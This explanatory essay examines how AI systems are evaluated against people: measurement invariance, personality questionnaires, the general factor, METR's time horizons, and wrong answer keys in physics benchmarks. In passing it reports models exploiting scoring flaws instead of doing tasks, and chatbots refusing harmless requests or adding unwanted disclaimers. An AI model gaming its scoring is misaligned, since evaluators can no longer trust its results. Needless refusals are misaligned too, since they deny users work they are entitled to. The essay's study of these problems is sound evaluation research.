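Burnell and colleagues would also give people the same tools as the AI system. A test of historical knowledge that lets a system search the web measures how well the system searches, so people need the same access for a fair comparison. So far the paper's profiles describe only imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues judge existing benchmarks insufficient for profiling real ones, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They are working with academic researchers on new tests that developers can't see in advance.

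## Whether a test score means the same for a person and a model

Giving a person and a model the same questions, tools and time makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that equal scores mean equal ability. The four positions first disagree here. Chen and colleagues treat success in human examinations as much the same evidence whether it comes from a person or a model, and Maudlin disagrees. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues require each question to make broadly the same demands on both. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare people from different cultures, and they have a formal test for it.

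### How equal scores can hide unequal ability

Psychologists often describe a test score with the factor model:

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept is the expected score of a test-taker whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. The loading is how many points each extra unit of ability adds, and the noise covers everything else, such as luck. A difference in average scores reflects a difference in ability only if both groups have the same intercept and the same loading. Full measurement invariance is slightly stricter, requiring that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of every score, whichever group they belong to.

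An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a reasoning test has 100 questions, and people's scores follow the formula 20 + 10 × ability. A person with an ability of 5 scores 70. A model has memorised the answers to 40 typical questions from its training text. It gets those right whatever its ability, and on the other 60 it does as well as a person of equal ability would. Its expected score is

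40 + 0.6 × (20 + 10 × ability) = 52 + 6 × ability

A model with an ability of only 3 therefore also scores 70, when it would have scored 50 without the memorised answers. Memorisation raises the intercept from 20 to 52, and it lowers the loading from 10 to 6 because 40 of the questions no longer depend on ability.

Loadings can differ for other reasons. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of speed. Some intelligence tests reward quick responses because, in people, they tend to go with high mental ability. Small language models usually respond faster than large ones, but this doesn't make them more intelligent.

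To test for invariance, researchers give the same questions to many members of both groups and use confirmatory factor analysis. They first check whether the same questions belong together in each group (configural invariance). Next they force the loadings to be equal across the groups and see whether the factor model fits the data noticeably worse, then do the same with the intercepts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers cannot interpret a difference between the groups until the intercepts have passed too. For answers on a rating scale, the points at which test-takers move from one option to the next must also match.

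This procedure compares questions with one another, so it cannot distinguish higher ability from memorisation that raises every question's intercept in proportion to its loading. It also needs a sample of test-takers from each group, and researchers disagree about whether a language model is one test-taker or, because it can answer in the role of many different characters, a whole population.

### What happened with personality questionnaires

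Some of the clearest results come from personality questionnaires. They show how differently the same test can work for people and models, although they don't measure intelligence.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of about a million people. Such questionnaires include opposite statements, for example that the respondent is an introvert and that they are an extravert. All three models tended to agree with both. The team measured this as a gap on a five-point scale. The gap was about zero on average for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

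The team also had each model fill in a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers to this questionnaire fall into five groups, known as the Big Five personality traits, but the models' answers did not. The factor model fitted them so badly that the team couldn't compare loadings and intercepts. Yet a standard reliability statistic, whose maximum is 1, reached 0.94 for Llama 2. That statistic depends on whether answers rise and fall together, which they will if a model simply agrees more in some roles than in others.

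A larger study came to a similar conclusion about newer models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people. They added a term to the factor model for bias, meaning a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the statement says. An anxious person gives a high number to "I worry about things" and a low one to "I keep my cool", so the trait moves the two answers in opposite directions. Bias moves them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated, then

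covariance of the two kinds of answer = variance of bias − variance of trait

A negative correlation between the two kinds of answer means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. For anxiety and related feelings, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models. Five of the models gave the same number to every statement.

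If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both statements above, it will look anxious on a questionnaire that contains only statements like the first, calm on one that contains only statements like the second, and average on a balanced one. Meyer and colleagues showed that a tester can produce a chosen profile this way by selecting which statements to include. This bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models, which were the most capable in the study, and on two traits their typical bias was no larger than a person's.

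Some recent models do better when they imitate particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's Big Five answers with those of models given information about each person. Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b reproduced the way the questions group together in people's answers when given only demographic facts. Qwen 3.5 Plus did not when it was instead given each person's results from experiments on reasoning biases. Matching the grouping is a first step, but it isn't enough to make the scores comparable.

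Some researchers think this standard is too strict. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that even human groups often fail these tests, so a model's failure is weak evidence about the model. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that a widely used index of how much people value personal freedom lacks invariance across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the strict requirement. This is a good reason not to give a narrow failure much weight, but the failure that Meyer and colleagues found was not narrow, since the correlation had opposite signs in the two groups.

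### The general factor in people and in models

The results for personality tests don't necessarily carry over to ability tests, because agreeing with everything earns few marks when answers are right or wrong. On ability tests, people and models do seem to have something in common. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether a single ability causes this pattern or the factor merely summarises it.

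Models show the pattern even more strongly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for an average of 65.6% of the differences between models on each test (the sum of the squared factor loadings, 7.87, divided by 12). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

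A higher percentage doesn't mean that models have more general intelligence than people. Half of the 12 tests had more than 500 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring. Having more questions makes scores more reliable, which raises correlations. The average correlation for the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a good human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability.

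Below the general factor, models' abilities were structured less like people's. Ilić and Gignac expected four groups of abilities familiar from human research but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. They note that their tests may not have been good enough to separate the others. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks that produced three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors researchers find evidently depends on which models and tests they include.

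In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor has changed over time. His data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the scores are missing. All 28 correlations among eight of the benchmarks were positive. (One passage of the paper attributes the 28 correlations to six benchmarks, but six would make only 15 pairs.) He then used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis, to find the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the differences between models.

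| Models | Number of models | Number of benchmarks | Share of differences captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| Released from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The drop from 92% to 77% is the "fall" in the title. Krakauer attributes it to a change in how companies built models. At first they all made larger versions of much the same model, so every skill improved together. Later they began to specialise, for instance in writing code or in long chains of reasoning.

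That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Each of the two main periods has only seven models, and the 64% figure comes from four. Such small samples also inflate the percentages. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the leading combination still captured 58% or more of the differences in one shuffle out of twenty. The real figures are well above that, so the general factor was present in both periods. He could not confirm a second factor in either. Saturation may also have contributed to the fall, because scores near the top of a benchmark differ too little to correlate strongly with anything.

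### Whether the factor is mostly size

In a group of children aged 5 to 15, spelling, running speed and shoe size would all correlate, because older children spell better, run faster and have bigger feet. Size and training data could produce similar correlations among language models' test scores. A company that can afford a larger model usually trains it on more text too, which makes the model better at nearly everything.

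Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that most attempts to extract capabilities from benchmark scores are flawed. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for people, ignores a language model's size, so the main factor it finds often just reflects size. Computer scientists use a different method, which predicts scores from size but ignores measurement error. Kearns combines the two in a statistical model where size affects capabilities, capabilities affect scores, and scores can contain error. The dominant factor that had reflected size disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than the computer scientists' method did.

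The number of adjustable values in a model, one measure of its size, correlated at 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor, which leaves most of the differences between models unexplained. But they had no figures for the amount and quality of the training text. Krakauer's adjustment for release date removes steady progress over time, and the leading combination still captured 77% of the variation. However, models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and data.

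Even a general factor unrelated to size could differ from the human one. If the same single ability lay behind two tests, with the same intercepts and the same positive loadings in people and models, the group with more of that ability would have the higher average on both. Haznitrama and colleagues' results on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern, do not fit this. People got about 81% right with pictures, but only 43% or 44% when letters and symbols replaced the figures. Models did better with text than with pictures, and the best models matched or beat people on the text versions.

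The team also tested ten models and eleven people on a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. On the harder picture version, people scored 0.88 out of 1 from memory and nearly 1 when they could see their earlier moves. The models always had a record of earlier moves, yet several scored close to zero. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the pictures, although the text contained no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people had difficulty remembering the state of the game, while the models had difficulty using information they already had. Eleven people is a small sample, and newer models read pictures better, but the example shows that the same score can reflect different difficulties in people and models.

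### The proposal to stop using human tests

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such findings that language models should be evaluated with tests designed for AI instead of human tests. They compare giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. A human test likewise takes its meaning from a population that doesn't include language models.

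They also object that many studies could hardly have produced a negative result. People's average scores on a Big Five questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. A model that gives the same answer to every statement also scores near the middle, because about half the statements are scored in reverse. Its average then looks human even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say. Similarly, a new benchmark of "intelligence" may correlate with older ones only because scores on all of them rise with the computing power used in training.

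People may wrongly assume that a model that passes an exam has the other skills they would expect of a person who passes it. Someone who passes the bar exam, for example, has probably also learned not to invent court cases. Models did well on the exam, but a US judge later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up.

Sühr and colleagues propose that researchers work out how models actually differ and build tests for those differences. Such research would have some advantages over psychology, because a tester can ask the same model the same question with the answers in a different order, or train all the models on a task beforehand so that none has an unfair start. They accept that benchmarks can rank models and that comparing a model's results with people's can be informative. But measurement invariance is necessary when the number of correct answers is supposed to measure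 the same ability, such as legal reasoning, in people and models.

A test made for AI can also fail to measure how models behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five very consistent factors. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. Raters judged models that described themselves as cautious to be no more cautious than the others. The problem seems to come from asking models about themselves, which ability tests don't do. Still, the questionnaire passed all the usual consistency checks, so a test designed for models still needs to be checked against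 their behaviour.

### Matched experiments

In their earlier questionnaire study, Sühr and colleagues wrote that human tests could still be useful where models behave enough like people, but that researchers would have to establish this case by case. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have begun to do so on a large scale in *COGGYM*. They collected 258 experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 published papers and ran them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the experiments have no correct answer. For example, participants might judge how much each of several people is to blame for an accident.

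CogGym stores each experiment as a single specification, which software turns into a web page for people and a prompt for models, so both groups get closely matched instructions, materials and response options. For each experiment, the team calculated R², the squared correlation between the average human answers and the average model answers. To see how high R² could reasonably go, they split the human participants into two random halves and compared the halves' answers.

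| Type of experiment | Best model compared with people | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

R² avoids part of the problem with intercepts and loadings because it depends only on whether the answers follow the same pattern from case to case. If a model assigned ten points more blame than people did in every case, or spread its ratings twice as widely, R² would still be 1. A perfectly reversed pattern would also score 1, because the correlation is squared, so the direction of the correlation has to be checked too. A second measure, which compares the whole spread of answers, detects differences in level. On text, the best model was about twice as far from people by this measure as the two halves of the human sample were from each other. On video, it was more than three times as far.

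Larger models generally came closer to the human pattern, but progress was much slower than on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks over the same two years. Results also varied greatly between experiments on the same topic, sometimes within a single paper. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others. This supports Sühr and colleagues' warning against assuming that a human test works the same way in models as in people. But banning such tests altogether would lose information, because only a matched experiment can identify the cases where people and models respond alike.

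Wu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the low figures. They repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, against 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noisy human data or mistakes in converting the experiments probably don't explain the whole gap. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments from the materials alone, so its training data probably included some of them. However, its answers didn't match people's significantly better on those 29.

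Another possibility is that the models differ from people because they reason better. Only 11 of the experiments had published accuracy figures, and their results count against this explanation. People averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference small enough to be chance, and Gemini resembled people more closely where it was more accurate. Where there is no right answer, as with blame, a low R² means that a model judges the cases differently from people, but it doesn't show whose judgement is better.

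## Human working time as a measure, and where it runs out

Matched experiments such as those in CogGym can show whether people and models respond alike, but they don't provide a unit of task difficulty. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as that unit. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and calculates the task length at which the model fails half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon.

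Measuring tasks by human working time lets very weak and very strong models fit on one chart, because any task a person can finish has a length. Lee (2026) gives these figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
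| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), using 170 tasks ranging from questions that take a few seconds to research problems that take a working day. METR explains its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

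METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. When METR has no reliable times, it usually asks an expert to estimate how long the task would take.

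To test a model, METR first tries different harnesses on a small separate set of tasks and picks one that suits the model. The model then attempts each task in the main set about six times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for attempts where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and they change the scores of those attempts.

The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The formula that METR gave in a note in March 2026 is equivalent to

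p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and β is 1, its chance of success is 20% on an eight-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task, which makes its 80% horizon 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the curve would be shallower, and the 80% horizon would be only seven and a half minutes, though the 50% horizon would still be two hours. Real curves can also be shallow. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, so the 12-hour figure is a poor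 guide to what it could do reliably.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, so it measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work unaided. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

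A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length evidently made some of these tasks much harder for it than others.

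The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knew the program. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software scores it.

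Finally, the horizon is for software tasks, and horizons differ for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for the models of the time on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, but were growing at similar rates. The shorter horizons are consistent with the poor results on visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. A single horizon for all mental work would require weighting the domains, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single score would apply to it.

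### How the task suite filled up

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest were estimates.

The new tasks changed the results for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also changed its testing software, but it attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to chance. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with every 165 days on the old one. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites don't measure quite the same thing.

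Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what the new suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for the model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. Cotra, who also works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too low. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

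The upper end of the interval is so high because METR can locate the 50% point only if it has tasks on both sides of it, including some that the model usually fails. If the suite's five hardest tasks each took a person 20 hours and a model succeeded at four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks would run from about 28% to 99%. With β at 1, a 28% success rate would mean a horizon of about eight hours, and a 99% rate would mean about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work. METR's real intervals are narrower because results on easier tasks help to fix the curve, but the estimate then relies on the curve in place of the missing hard tasks.

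That makes the shape of the curve important, and better performance can even shorten a model's 50% horizon. In its March note, METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures required a shallow curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve was steeper. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, as one would expect of a more reliable model.

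METR also recalculated the 50% horizon without the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. For most models it changed by no more than 5% or 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from just under 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, although the drop looks like contamination. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of tasks that require making a program or another model work better, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at these. METR concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of formula.

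### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The new test suite has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and some open-ended tasks that software can't score.

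The horizon kept growing on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

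No task in the previous suite took more than 30 hours, so an update that reaches a working week extends the scale considerably. The exact figure is less certain, because most human times in the new suite are estimates. In its March note, METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. If the same is true of longer tasks, one estimated at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160.

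The models did less well on tasks that depend on judgment. In one, they had to design a new AI evaluation for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Claude Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar", a modest but real improvement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Both accounts can be true, since a design can be barely acceptable without being one that a researcher would choose to use. METR's grades are more informative because they distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

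In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

The usual explanation for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to become clear. The same difficulty affects measurement. Human working time is a good unit for tasks where everyone agrees on whether the work is finished, but a person can spend a week on a research plan and still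 have a bad one.

OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart gives a badly misleading picture of real work. Faisal reports that the horizon on real tasks at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours.

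Naam extrapolated those longer figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure them. Unclear or impossible requests also make an 80% standard much harder to meet. If a sixth of all requests were like that, a model would have to succeed at 96% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage this only on very short tasks. Still, METR's own results on messy tasks point in the same direction, so the method of calculation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The companies' figures are a better guide to how much of an employee's work a model can take over, although they describe only two unusual workplaces.

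### Whether longer tasks are harder for models

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to take any shape, provided that longer tasks were never easier on average:

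log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for models. In METR's version f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian estimated its shape from the data and used the same f for every model. They also fitted a fuller version from item response theory, a family of methods that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In that version every task has its own difficulty, which its human time predicts only roughly.

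The curve they found is close to a straight line for most lengths, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was not much harder for models than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When the two statisticians held back part of the data and predicted it from the rest, their versions did better than a straight line.

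This is much like a failure of measurement invariance. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ a great deal for people but very little for models. This might be partly because people spend much of a short task typing and looking things up. METR has noticed that models often write a program in one go and need to look up less. In the table of horizons, much of the rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 took place in this flat region, so it probably represents less progress than the tenfold figure suggests.

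Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find that human time is a good guide to difficulty over the whole range. But their result is a reason for caution about the longer tasks that METR is now adding, because the line relating human time to difficulty may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If difficulty stopped rising with human time there, the newest models would look further ahead than they are.

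### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain, but METR's calculation treats them as exact. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual attempts have times within about a factor of three of the task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be ones whose times are too high, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

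Failed attempts create an error in the opposite direction. Suppose three programmers try a task. One finishes in four hours, and the other two give up after eight. METR averages only the successful attempts, so it records four hours, although the typical programmer in this group would have needed more than eight.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data at the end of November in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for the small number of attempts at each task and for the guesswork in the estimated times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

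The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, as one would expect of errors that affect all tasks alike. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. The trend is therefore better established than any single model's horizon.

That reassurance depends on the errors being similar for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have found stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. Stronger programmers would finish sooner, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with the rest. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. The growing share of estimated times could also bias the trend in either direction.

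### The price of timing people

One remedy is to time more people on longer tasks. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task, about a month's work, would cost at least $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which would bring the cost to $32,000. One task would not be enough, and twenty would cost $640,000. An organisation or a government could pay that, but Lee doubts that METR could find enough willing, experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for several weeks.

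Time may be a tighter limit than money. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 40 hours to 160 in about seven months, and to 2,000 hours, a working year, in less than two years. To measure a horizon of a year, METR would need some tasks that take a person longer than that. Even if it started timing people on year-long tasks today, at that rate the best models' horizons would be ten times longer by the time the first person finished.

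Researchers can estimate how long a task would take a person instead of waiting for someone to finish it, and METR already does this for most of its long tasks. The accuracy of an estimate depends on the estimator's experience with similar work, though, and few people have done the same kind of year-long project often enough to know how long it usually takes. Projects of that size also tend to involve several people, who divide the work and correct one another, so it isn't clear whose hours to count.

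Some tasks have no human completion time to estimate, because no person has completed them. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without proving it, so their combined hours are not a completion time. Like human success rates, working time therefore can't rank unsolved problems by difficulty.

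## When the answer key or the grader is weaker than the system

Experts make mistakes when they write a test's answer key, even for problems that people have solved. These mistakes matter little while a system is far below the experts' level, because nearly every answer that differs from the key is the system's error. As the system improves, it makes fewer errors but the mistakes in the key remain, so they eventually account for most of the disagreements.

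Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them. System A answers every question correctly, so it matches the key only on the 80 questions where the key is right, and scores 80. System B answers 75 of those 80 correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 15 of the other 20, so it scores 90. B scores ten points higher than A even though at least 20 of B's answers are wrong.

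The general formula is

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

where e is the share of questions with a wrong key, a is how often the system is right on the sound questions, and m is how often it gives the experts' wrong answer on the rest. A perfect system scores 1 − e. A weaker one beats it if e × m is larger than (1 − e) × (1 − a), which in the example is 0.15 against 0.05. If only two keys in 100 were wrong and B repeated the experts' mistakes at the same rate, A would win. But a system that was right on 99% of the sound questions would still beat A. A key with a few errors can therefore separate weak systems but not nearly perfect ones.

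B might repeat the experts' mistakes because both are prone to the same wrong step, or because B's training text included the mistake or even the answer key.

Test-makers can also raise the share of wrong keys in a benchmark by accident. To keep a test hard, they often discard the questions on which current models' answers match the key. Suppose they write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and try them on a model that is right 90% of the time. The model gets 95 of the 950 sound questions wrong and disagrees with nearly all of the 50 wrong keys. If the test-makers keep only the questions it was marked wrong on, about a third of the finished benchmark will have wrong keys, up from 5%.

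### What physicists found when they re-graded the tests

In late 2025 The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored only 9.1% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. In 2026 OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol still had an official score of only 32%. Physicists who used such models in their work had a higher opinion of them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigated the difference by having physicists review six benchmarks, mostly in their own subfields.

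The reviewers sorted failures into three kinds. In a model error, the question and key are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right but the scoring program rejects its answer. In a benchmark error, the question or the key is faulty. The table gives the counts, with GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over repeated attempts before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
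|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On the first four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. They judged the model to be at fault on only 12. On the last two benchmarks, they reviewed questions regardless of whether the model had failed them.

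Some of the faults are easy to see. The answer to one question in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, is a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The key gives −√2 because of an arithmetic error in the last line, and the model's answer of 2 − √2 is right. A question in PRISM-Physics is about how long an electron was in flight, but it includes no distance or timing data. The key gives 33 nanoseconds, while the model answered that the time couldn't be determined.

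The grading program for PHYBench compares how formulas are written. When the key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18 and the model wrote P/(3√6), which is equal, the program gave the model no marks. Such errors can change a ranking, as in the invented example. The original grading put GPT-5.6 Sol 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on PHYBench, but the two were level after correction.

Almost all of the rise in the corrected HLE-Physics score comes from removing questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on the equivalent of about 96 of the 202 original questions, and on about 91 of the 116 that remained after the correction. The correction is fair only if the 86 removed questions were faulty. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56. Most of these disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, but in 22 cases one reviewer attributed the failure to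 the model and the other did not. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them.

The CritPt result is harder to explain away. Because the official solutions are secret, the physicists worked out their own. They also repaired faulty questions where they could. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against their solutions on the 56 problems they had the expertise to review. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice its official score. Anthropic commissioned separate corrections to CritPt and reported a score of 88.4% for its own Claude Fable 5.1.

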